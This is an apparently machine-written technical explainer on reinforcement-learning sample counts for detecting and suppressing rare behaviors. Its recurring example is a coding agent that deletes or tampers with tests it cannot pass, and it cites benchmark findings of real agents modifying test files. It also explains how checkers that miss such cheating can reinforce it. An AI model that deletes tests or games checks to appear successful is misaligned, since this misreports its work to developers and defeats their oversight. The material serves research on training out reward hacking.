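# How many samples reinforcement learning needs to find and remove rare behaviors

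## How reinforcement learning acts on a behavior, and what makes a behavior rare

Reinforcement learning is a stage of a language model's training in which the model produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics and programming, and also to train out unwanted behavior, such as cheating on a task or giving dangerous advice. The algorithm learns only from outputs the model produces during training, which include many examples of a behavior that appears in one output in ten but hardly any of a behavior that appears in one in a million. A widely used model may still answer enough requests to show the rarer behavior every day.

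Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to repair software, deletes a test it cannot pass in one of every 10,000 attempts. The rate is hypothetical, but the behavior is real. Developers commonly reward such agents for passing a hidden test suite, and Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways to get that reward without doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", a category that also includes rewriting assertions and skipping tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, compared three proprietary coding agents and found that only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file.

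Suppose the developers subtract a point from the reward whenever an episode ends with a test missing. Whether that removes the habit depends on how often the model deletes a test during training and on how the algorithm uses those episodes.

### From a sampled output to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given an input. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training, which for a coding agent is a whole episode of reading, editing and running commands. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current policy and not from a fixed set of examples. A developer could write a thousand examples of test deletion by hand and train against them right away, but purely on-policy training can't act on test deletion until the policy produces a rollout that contains it.

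In practice, the rollouts used for an update do not always come from the current policy. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, draws 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts and then makes 16 updates before it samples again, so the later updates use text from a slightly older policy. With 8,192 rollouts per round of sampling, the agent in the example would delete a test slightly less than once per round on average.

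The reward is the score a rollout receives. It may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The same score can be good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable rollouts. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the baseline.

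REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the family, moves the model's parameters θ in this direction:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is the input, y a rollout from the policy π_θ, r its reward and b the baseline. The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The advantage, r − b, scales the update and sets its sign, so y becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. E is an average over rollouts that the policy itself produces. An output that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts therefore has a weight of one in 10,000 in the average, and it contributes nothing to a batch in which it does not occur. The baseline does not change this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting it leaves the expected direction unchanged and only makes the estimate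 less noisy.

Most current RLVR systems take their baseline from a group, the set of rollouts for one prompt that the algorithm scores against each other. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which sampled 64 outputs per question and gave rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

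Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at one task. Ten repair the fault and get a reward of 1, five fail honestly and get 0, and one deletes the test and gets −1. The mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so each repair gets an advantage of 0.72, each honest failure −0.92, and the deletion −2.6. If the checker fails to detect the deletion and counts the passing suite as a success, the deletion instead gets an advantage of +0.67, and the update makes deletion more likely. Both cases contain a sighting, which is a rollout that shows the behavior, but only the first contains a penalized sighting, which is one that the reward marks down.

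Raising the penalty for a rare behavior helps less than one might hope, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. In a group of 16, no rollout's advantage can fall below −3.87, whether the penalty for the deletion is two points or two hundred. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the size of the penalty matters again. GRPO also gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so it penalizes the sensible file-reading along with the command that removed the test, and relies on other rollouts to restore credit to the sensible steps. A single penalized example does not erase the behavior, because GRPO uses a clipping rule from an older algorithm, PPO. At the usual setting, the rule stops pushing a token's probability down once it has dropped by a fifth since the batch was sampled.

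If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. *DAPO* therefore discards prompts on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with prompts that produced both successes and failures.

Many recipes keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and penalize the policy for departing from it, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_start(y | x). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as the textbook, explain that the penalty is needed because a learned reward model has flaws, which a policy free to drift may end up exploiting. For the test-deleting agent, the penalty slows the growth of deletion if the checker wrongly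 rewards it, but it also resists pushing deletion below the starting model's rate. The penalty usually acts through sampled text too, since the training code compares the two models on the same rollouts that it scores. Its use has declined with RLVR. The textbook reports that many reasoning recipes switch it off entirely, and *DAPO* dropped it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

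### Two ways of being rare

"Once in 10,000 episodes" leaves open which episodes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of an input as the chance that one sampled output to it shows the behavior in question. The overall rate is the average of that probability over all inputs of a given distribution, and very different agents can share one:

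| How the agent deletes tests | Share of tasks affected | Chance of deletion on an affected task | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common on rare inputs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| In between | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unlikely on every input | all | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

These agents look the same when sampled once on each of many random tasks, so telling them apart requires repeated sampling on the same task. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures. Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it is positive for the agent that reliably deletes on a few tasks and zero for the agent that has a small chance of deleting on every task. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each of many queries gets one answer, so small probabilities add up.

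Real models seem to have both problems. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refused nearly every time. The other problem appears in *EvilGenie*, which found far more cheating on ambiguously specified problems than on clear ones, and in Gui's runs, where attempts to dig up the answer clustered on the hardest tasks. An average over all tasks would hide that clustering.

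Group scoring penalizes deletion in the top row of the table but not in the bottom row. In the top row, deletion is unlikely on every task, so it appears in about one group of 16 out of every 625, usually in a single rollout. That rollout gets a large negative advantage because the others in its group score higher. In the bottom row, deletion is certain on one task in 10,000. When that task comes up, all 16 rollouts delete the test, so their rewards are equal, their advantages are zero, and the step does not reduce the behavior. *DAPO*'s filter would discard the prompt because it had no successes. The zero advantages follow from the formula, and they are likely only when deletion is nearly certain. If the agent deleted the test nine times in ten on that task, roughly four groups in five would contain some other outcome to compare against. A baseline averaged over the whole batch would avoid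 the problem, because the 16 deletions would still score below the rollouts on other tasks.

### Dispositions, sightings and support

A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way under some conditions, whether or not the behavior appears in a given sample. The agent that is slightly prone to deleting tests on every task has the disposition in all 10,000 episodes, including the 9,999 in which it leaves the tests alone. Elicitation probability measures the disposition on one input, while a sighting only records that the behavior appeared in a sample. When a stretch of training contains no sightings, the disposition may be gone or the samples may have missed it, and the algorithm applies the same updates either way. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that this problem gets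 worse as a model improves, because it samples fewer bad outputs and so receives fewer direct corrections for those that remain.

Even if nobody has seen a language model produce a behavior, the model almost always gives it a nonzero probability. The set of outputs with nonzero probability is called the support of the policy. The model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every possible next token a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that every finite output the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. Exact zeros arise almost only when the sampler forbids certain tokens or cuts off the tail of the distribution.

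An output can have a positive probability and still be too unlikely to sample in practice. If it is 200 tokens long and each token has a probability of one half given the ones before, the output's probability is around 10⁻⁶⁰. But a behavior can include many outputs, and its probability is the sum of theirs. For example, an agent can delete a test by removing the file, emptying it or overwriting it, after any of countless preambles. So a behavior may be quite likely even though every exact wording of it is extremely unlikely.

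Training therefore depends on the practical support, the outputs likely to appear within a given number of samples. Wu and colleagues observe that with n samples per question, correct answers with a probability far below 1/n rarely appear. The same arithmetic applies to misconduct. If a model performs a deletion in one in 10,000 episodes, that behavior is outside the practical support for a developer who samples 500 episodes, but well inside it for one who samples a million from the same model. The practical support also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the output distribution above 1 and sharpens it below 1.

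### Three routes by which a probability can fall

A behavior can change during training even if it never appears in the samples. Zhao and colleagues describe three ways the probability of a bad output can fall. In the first, which we call direct penalty, the policy samples the output and the update lowers its probability. In the second, displacement, other outputs gain probability, so this one loses some because the total must be one. In the third, carry-over, the update lowers the probability of similar outputs and the correction generalizes to this one.

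Displacement can make a behavior much rarer even if the behavior never appears during training. Suppose that on some task the agent repairs the fault 60% of the time, fails honestly 39.99% of the time and deletes the test 0.01% of the time. If training raises the share of repairs to 95% and the other outcomes shrink in proportion, deletion drops from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 80,000.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a simplified softmax policy over a finite list of actions, an update shifts the raw score of an unsampled action by an amount proportional to that action's own probability. A very rare action's score hardly moves, so most of the probability it gains or loses comes from changes to the other actions. Unsampled actions go down when rewarded actions dominate the batch and, by the same formula, go up when penalized actions dominate. If an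 agent gets heavy penalties for honest failure, some of the freed probability may therefore pass to deletion. Plyusov and colleagues want to keep rare correct solutions, which fade when training reinforces the common ones, whereas a developer in this case wants to remove a rare behavior.

Carry-over is harder to quantify. All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so a penalty for skipping a test could also make the agent less likely to delete one, or to do either on a task it has never seen. But if the checker misses a skipped test and rewards the agent, that reward could also make deletion more likely. How much a correction carries over depends on how the network represents skipping and deleting, and only experiments can measure it.

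Which of these routes can work depends on why the behavior is rare. Probabilities sum to one separately for each input, so making better conduct more likely on ordinary tasks does not, by that arithmetic alone, make deletion less likely on the rare task that triggers it. If the triggering task never comes up in training, direct penalty and displacement have no chance to act on it, so only carry-over can reduce deletion there. An agent with a small chance of deletion on every task is easier to correct, because any task can produce a deletion to penalize, and displacement can act on each task the agent learns to solve honestly.

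## The mathematics of seeing and suppressing a rare behavior

To stop the coding agent from deleting tests, developers need enough rollouts to see a deletion at all and enough to make deletions rarer. The first number follows from elementary probability. The second depends on how the policy responds to a penalty, and in the simplest model of that response, each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many rollouts as the one before.

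### How many samples a sighting takes

If every sample independently shows the behavior with probability p, a single sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one sighting is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For that chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Taking only 1/p samples gives one sighting on average but leaves a 37% chance of seeing none.

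| Chance per sample (p) | Samples for a 50% chance of a sighting | Samples for a 95% chance | Chance of a sighting in 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 3,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,930 | 30,000 | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,300 | 300,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,000 | 3 million | 0.8% |

The last column is for 8,192 rollouts, the number *DAPO* draws in one round of sampling. A round that size will almost certainly include a behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 rollouts and will probably miss one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. Each row applies to only one sampling setting, because changing the temperature changes p.

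By the same rule, if a behavior doesn't appear in n samples, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derived the exact limit for small medical trials, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and used it to plan sample sizes. For example, if seven patients take a protective treatment alongside a chemotherapy drug that can damage hearing, and none loses hearing, the true rate of hearing loss is below 31% with 90% confidence.

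Regulators use 3/n for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The figure is an upper limit on the rate, so an agent that deleted no tests in 30,000 episodes may delete one as often as once in 10,000 episodes or as rarely as once in a billion.

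### A training run, worked through

In training, the relevant p is the chance that a random rollout shows the behavior and is penalized for it. This is the product of the share of inputs on which the behavior can occur, the elicitation probability on those inputs, and the share of occurrences that are penalized.

A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, produces 2.05 million rollouts. Suppose the behavior can occur on one prompt in 1,000, and that on such a prompt it occurs in one rollout in 1,000. About 128 of the run's 128,000 prompts are then affected. They produce 2,048 rollouts, and the behavior occurs in about two of them. The chance that it never occurs in the whole run is e^−2.05, or 13%. If the reward penalizes only half of the cases, the expected number of penalized cases is about one, and the chance of none rises to 36%. Lowering that chance to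 5% would take about six million rollouts, or nearly three runs of this length.

The catch share is easy to forget because the logs don't show it. Medical trials have the same problem. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of many trials, recommends asking how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and also how thoroughly they looked. Similarly, a checker that detects deleted files but not emptied ones records few sightings, however many rollouts it scores.

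The three numbers have interchangeable effects on the expected number of sightings, but not on the chance of seeing none. If the behavior always occurs on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, its overall rate is still one in a million and the expected number of sightings is still two. But the sightings would come 16 at a time, and a run that draws 128,000 prompts has an 88% chance of never drawing an affected one. Only drawing more prompts reduces that chance, not adding rollouts per prompt. If the 128,000 draws come from repeated passes over a fixed set of 20,000 prompts, the chance that the set contains even one affected prompt is 2%.

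*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a policy stores separate scores for every situation, the gradient for a situation left out of training is exactly zero. A bad choice there can survive any amount of training. A language model doesn't store separate scores for each input, so training on other inputs may still change its behavior on the one left out.

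### Why each tenfold reduction costs ten times as much

Suppression needs a model of the policy. The simplest one has two actions on one task: the agent deletes the test with probability p or behaves honestly with probability 1 − p. Each action has a raw score θ, and the softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities. Deletion earns −c and honest conduct earns 0, so the average reward is −cp. A small rise in deletion's score raises p by p(1 − p) times that rise, and a small rise in the honest score lowers p by the same amount. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the scores move as follows:

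dθ_delete/dt = −c p(1 − p)

dθ_honest/dt = +c p(1 − p)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Deletion's score therefore falls relative to the honest score at a rate of 2c p(1 − p), and multiplying by p(1 − p) once more converts the change in scores into a change in probability:

dp/dt = −2c p²(1 − p)²

The square is what makes rare behavior hard to remove. One factor of p is there because deletions supply a share p of the rollouts. The other comes from the softmax, since a given shift in score changes a small probability by a small amount. When p is small, the equation says almost exactly that 1/p grows at the constant rate 2c:

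1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + 2ct

So a run that reduces the agent's deletion rate, p, from one in 100 attempts to one in 1,000 adds 900 to 1/p. Reducing it further to one in 10,000 adds another 9,000.

The same result is easier to picture one rollout at a time. Suppose each penalized sighting multiplies the odds of deletion by a fixed factor e^(−k), where k combines the learning rate, the size of the batch and the advantage. With k = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, each sighting cuts the odds by about 10%. That is a good return on a single example, and it does not get worse as deletion becomes rarer. What gets worse is the wait, because sightings arrive at rate p. Going from p₀ to p₁ takes about

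n ≈ (1/k)(1/p₁ − 1/p₀)

rollouts, and ln(p₀/p₁)/k sightings.

| Deletion rate before | Deletion rate after | Rollouts needed (k = 0.1) | Penalized sightings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 900,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 million | 23 |

A stronger penalty or a higher learning rate raises k and, within limits, lowers the figures in every row. But seeing the behavior for the first time still takes 1/p₀ rollouts on average, whatever the value of k.

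The formula gives a final rate close to 1/(kn) for any behavior that began well above that level, so after a long run its starting rate hardly matters. With k = 0.1 and the 2.05 million rollouts of the worked run, an agent that started out deleting tests in one attempt in ten and an agent that started at one in 1,000 both finish near one in 205,000. A behavior that starts well below 1/(kn) barely changes. The behavior in the worked run, which occurs at a rate of one in 1,000 on a thousandth of the prompts, is penalized once if the reward catches half of its occurrences, and it ends the run about nine-tenths as common as it began. Even that small reduction assumes that the correction on one affected prompt carries over in full to the others.

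### Checking the result against the theory of bandits

Mathematicians have long studied this model as the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, the softmax policy's shortfall from the best possible reward after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that it cannot shrink faster. Their upper and lower bounds are far apart. For two actions that start equally likely and a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall is at most 20/t and eventually at least c²/(6t), where the reward gap c is at most one. The two-action formula gives a shortfall of 1.25/t, which lies between these bounds.

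Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, treats training as a continuous process and finds the same 1/t rate. For a related algorithm, he derives dp/dt = −αΔp², where Δ is the reward gap and α is the learning rate. The solution is p(t) = p(0)/(1 + αΔp(0)t), so 1/p again grows linearly with t.

In real training, each update uses a gradient estimated from a sample, not the exact gradient. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, adds noise to the rewards and finds that, with two actions, the difference in scores still drifts at an average rate of 2ηΔπ(1 − π), where η is the learning rate and π the probability of the better action. He also notes that once an action's score is very negative, its probability is tiny and further updates to that score become negligible. Bandit theorists usually measure an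 algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that regret grows only logarithmically when the learning rate is small enough, in both continuous and discrete time.

Logarithmic regret counts as good performance in that literature because the learner makes few mistakes along the way. But having few mistakes to learn from also makes a behavior slow to remove. The agent that starts at one deletion in 100 rollouts deletes only about 76 tests in 2.05 million rollouts, so training has few chances to penalize deletion. Walton points out that a faster decline than 1/t would conflict with the known logarithmic minimum for regret. That minimum applies to a learner that has to find out by trial which action is worse. Developers already know that deleting tests is bad, so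 they can avoid the limit by getting deletions from another source instead of waiting for the policy to sample them.

### What group scoring changes

Under GRPO, the effect of a rare deletion depends on the rest of its group. Suppose a group of N rollouts contains one deletion with reward −c, while the other N − 1 all earn 0. The mean is −c/N and the standard deviation is c√(N − 1)/N. The deletion's advantage is

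(−c + c/N) / (c√(N − 1)/N) = −√(N − 1)

The penalty c cancels. In a group of 16, the deletion gets an advantage of −3.87, the lowest possible for a group of that size, and each of the other 15 rollouts gets +0.26. If some of the honest rollouts repair the fault and others fail, the spread of rewards is wider and the deletion's advantage is usually closer to zero.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) gives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. When a fraction r̄ of the group's rollouts succeed, each failure has the advantage −√(r̄/(1 − r̄)), which becomes −√(N − 1) when only one of the N rollouts fails. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains a short proof of the same formula. The first paper also finds this pattern in training data. As accuracy rises, most advantages shrink toward zero, while failures become rarer and their advantages more negative.

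Software details can change this number substantially. Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which makes it −(N − 1)/√N, or −3.75 for a group of 16. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agent-training code that pools every step of every episode in a group and scores the steps against one another. Four episodes of 50 steps form a pool of 200, where the largest possible advantage is about 14, compared with 1.5 for a pool of four. If the coding agent's trainers scored individual steps this way, one command that deleted a test could receive a far larger negative advantage than a whole episode can under ordinary GRPO.

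All of this increases k, but it doesn't change how many samples it takes to see the behavior. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves this for rewards of 0 and 1 by showing that the expected GRPO update equals the gradient of the success probability multiplied by a factor between 2(N − 1)/N and √(N − 1), where N is the group size. For groups of 16, the factor is between 1.9 and 3.9, whatever the rate of the behavior. It approaches its upper limit as the behavior becomes rare, because nearly every group that contains the behavior then contains it only once. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable checkers, derives an equation for the probability of bad outputs under GRPO that contains the same [p(1 − p)]², multiplied by the gap in average advantage between good and bad outputs.

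That gap grows as p falls, so in large groups GRPO partly offsets the slowdown at first. This stops once deletions are too rare to appear twice in the same group, which for groups of 16 means somewhat below one attempt in 16. Below that rate, the slowdown again grows linearly with 1/p, but with a steeper slope.

If deletion occurs at a rate of one in 10,000, 99.8% of groups of 16 contain no deletion and so give no information about it. Uninformative groups are a known problem even when training on ordinary successes and failures. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient in one training run with groups of four. The paper instead drops the group average and gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, which raised accuracy by 45 percentage points at that group size.

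When deletion is rare, such a fixed baseline changes the individual updates more than their expected total effect. Each honest rollout now gets a small upward push, which takes a little probability from deletion even in groups where no deletion is sampled. In the two-action model, half of the expected decline comes from these small pushes and half from the occasional large push when a deletion is sampled, and the total is still proportional to p². The small pushes also provide no evidence about deletion. If deletion earned the same +1 reward as an honest repair, honest rollouts would still push it down by the same amount, and sampled deletions would cancel that effect on average.

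### When the rare behavior earns a reward

If the sign of the reward is flipped so that training reinforces the behavior, the equation becomes dp/dt = +2c p²(1 − p)², and 1/p falls at a nearly constant rate while p is small. With k = 0.1, a behavior that starts at one in 10,000 takes 90,000 rollouts to reach one in 1,000, but only about 10,000 more to reach one in two. A developer watching the training curves would see almost no change during the first 90,000 rollouts.

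Removal slows as a penalized behavior becomes rarer, because there are fewer instances to correct, while growth speeds up as a rewarded behavior becomes more common. A run of n rollouts reduces penalized behaviors to a rate of about 1/(kn), and a rewarded behavior must start above about the same rate to become common in a run of that length. So if one training run reduces deletion to one in 205,000, a second run of the same length in which the checker mistakenly rewards deletion is just about long enough to make it common again.

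Mei and colleagues give an example of how much the starting probabilities matter. A policy chooses among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starts with 94% of the probability on the worst one. If the best action starts with 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy comes close to the best action within 100 steps. If those two figures are swapped, the policy first learns the second-best action, then needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. This delay would be a problem if the highest-reward action were a rare, elegant proof, but it would give temporary protection if that action were a way of cheating.

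Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning shape what it learns later, built a toy model of this case. An honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, while a hack always gets a reward of 1. When the two start out equally likely, the policy learns to hack. When the hack starts out rare, the policy first learns to make honest attempts, and learns to hack only if training goes on long enough. In the continuous version of the model, it always learns to hack eventually. Sampling makes the outcome less predictable, because a few simulated runs sampled the hack early by chance and then learned it, even from some starting points that look safe when the policy follows the exact gradient. Geodesic describes the model as a source of intuitions, not evidence about language models.

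When a checker misses some deletions, deletion is sometimes penalized and sometimes rewarded. Suppose a deletion earns −1 if the checker catches it and +1 if it doesn't, while a repair earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. If the checker catches a share s of deletions, deletion earns 1 − 2s on average. The gradient lowers deletion's score only if that is less than the agent's average reward on the same task. The checker therefore has to catch more than 20% of deletions on a task where the agent succeeds honestly 60% of the time, and more than half on a task where it never does. So a checker that is good enough for easy tasks can still let training reinforce deletion on hard ones.

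GRPO makes the problem even worse on hard tasks. If 15 rollouts fail honestly and the sixteenth deletes the test without detection, the deletion's advantage is +3.87, the largest positive value possible in a group of 16. If the other 15 rollouts are honest repairs instead, all 16 rewards are equal and the undetected deletion's advantage is zero. In Gui's runs, attempts to dig up the answer clustered on the hardest tasks, which suggests that the first case is the more worrying one.

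### When the reward makes no difference

Some unwanted behavior earns the same reward as acceptable behavior. For example, an agent might fix a bug correctly while writing insulting comments that no checker reads. Geodesic shows that when two actions have the same above-average reward, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities. The more common action therefore becomes more likely relative to the rarer one, as long as some worse action remains to be unlearned. If the polite fix starts out far more common, the insulting one becomes relatively less likely even without a penalty, but the reverse happens if the insulting fix starts out more common.

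When two actions started out level in Geodesic's sampled runs, whichever one came up more often by chance in the early steps tended to win. Lattimore proves a more severe version of this for two actions with nearly equal rewards among many bad ones. Unless the learning rate is very small (roughly the square of the difference in reward, or less), training in effect picks one of the two at random while it is eliminating the bad actions. If it picks the slightly worse one, the better one is left with a tiny probability and takes a long time to recover.

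An agent might repair the fault, fail honestly or delete the test, with deletion so rare that training never samples it. According to the update formula of Plyusov and colleagues, deletion's score then hardly changes, whatever reward it would have earned, while repair's score rises by as much as failure's score falls. Under the softmax, deletion's probability therefore stays proportional to the square root of (repair probability × failure probability).

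If training moves repairs from 60% to 95% of attempts, deletion drops from one in 10,000 to about one in 22,000. It would drop to one in 80,000 if it shrank in proportion to honest failure, but training directly suppresses failure and not deletion. On a hard task, where repairs rise from 5% to 50%, the same formula makes deletion more than twice as common, about one in 4,400. Deletion gains some of the probability that failure loses, even though it is never rewarded. The proportional change is the same whether deletion starts at one in 10,000 or one in a billion, so displacement is the only force in the model that does not weaken as the behavior gets rarer.

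*Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking (a habit of reasoning explicitly about how to get reward), examines how far a low starting probability of such reasoning can protect a model. Its toy model gives each training environment a probability of such reasoning, a skill level with it and a skill level without it, and lets gains in one environment carry over to others. If reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do, more varied environments can offset a lower starting probability. The number of environments needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic axes, is close to a straight line. This fits the wait derived above, since carry-over allows sightings in one environment to shorten the wait in all the others. But the toy model assumes the carry-over, and the post calls several of the model's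 assumptions unrealistic, so the straight line is a hypothesis that needs experimental testing.

### Where the model fails

The two-action model treats a whole episode as one choice. A coding agent makes hundreds, and the value of each depends on what the agent does afterwards. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of decisions, with at most three actions at each, in which learning at one link depends on learning further along. The time a link needs grows at least as the 1.5th power of the time needed two links before it. The whole chain therefore takes an exponential number of gradient steps or worse, even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) traces the slowness to the case in which the best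 action has a probability close to zero. The chain is a deliberate worst case, and nobody should expect a coding agent to be that slow, but it shows that the constant in front of the 1/t rate is not guaranteed to be reasonable.

Clipping limits k. If a single token decides whether the agent deletes the test, its probability can fall by only one fifth per batch, apart from some overshoot, which lowers its log-probability by about 0.22. A lone rollout with an advantage of −3.87 reaches that limit sooner, but a penalty ten times larger would not lower the log-probability much further.

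The optimizer also affects k. Most language-model training uses Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. If a parameter's gradients have been small for a long time, a sighting can cause a large step, so k may rise as the behavior becomes rarer. The rise stops once sightings are further apart than the period over which Adam tracks gradient size, about 1,000 steps at a common setting. If more frequent behaviors use the same parameters, their gradients keep the divisor large, and the sighting doesn't cause a larger step. The averaging, called momentum, spreads each correction over the following steps without increasing its total size.

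A KL penalty keeps 1/p from growing without limit. If the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model multiplies the starting odds of deletion by e^(−c/β). For c = 1, this reduces the odds by a factof only seven at β = 0.5, but by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.1, which is too large for the limit to matter in most runs. Mei and colleagues analyze a similar term, a bonus for keeping the policy spread out, and find that the policy then approaches its limit exponentially fast rather than at the 1/t rate. However, the rate they guarantee is proportional to the smallest action probability, so a low floor on deletion's probability still takes a long time to reach.

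The two-action model gives each action its own score, so it leaves out the shared weights that make carry-over possible. This is its most serious omission. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a mild form of sharing, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of its features. The policy still reaches the best action, but only if the features satisfy certain conditions. Its average shortfall over T steps then shrinks as (ln T)/T.

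Sharing could help a great deal in an agent. Suppose skipping tests is much more common than deleting them, and each penalized skip lowers the log-odds of deletion by half as much as it lowers the log-odds of skipping. Once training has made skipping 100 times rarer, deletion is ten times rarer, even if no rollout ever contained a deletion. The one half is an assumption, and the actual strength of the link can't be derived mathematically.

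## How temperature, group size and exploration change what is sampled

If a coding agent deletes tests in one of every 10,000 rollouts, developers need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. That rate depends partly on the sampling settings. With the same weights, the agent can delete tests a thousand times more often at one setting than at another, and at some settings it never deletes any.

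### What temperature does to one rare choice

At each token, the model gives every candidate i a raw score z_i. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature T before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we divide one candidate's probability by another's. The odds between two candidates at temperature T are therefore their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

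Suppose that at one point in an episode the agent either deletes the test or leaves it alone, and that the odds of deletion are 1 to 10,000 at T = 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.7 the exponent is 1.43, and the odds drop to about 1.9 to a million. At T = 1.5 the exponent is 0.67, and the odds rise to about 2.2 to 1,000. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion takes about 1.6 million rollouts at T = 0.7 and about 1,400 at T = 1.5.

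A penalty that lowers deletion's raw score makes deletion less likely at every temperature. If developers train at T = 1.5 until the agent deletes a test only once in 10,000 attempts, it does so once in a million attempts at T = 1. Training at a lower temperature than users run the agent at is dangerous. If developers train at T = 0.7 until the rate is one in 10,000, the agent deletes a test about 1.6 times in 1,000 attempts at T = 1, sixteen times the rate measured in training.

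### What temperature does to a long output

The sampler applies the temperature at every token, so the effect on a whole episode depends on how the agent arrives at the deletion. These three agents all delete a test once in 10,000 episodes at T = 1:

| How the agent arrives at a deletion | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice with a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 in 1,000 |
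| Four choices in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 10 | 3.0 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| 100 opportunities, each with a chance of 1 in a million | 0.27 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 1,000 |

A developer who knows only the rate at temperature 1 could be wrong by a factor of eight about the rate at temperature 1.5.

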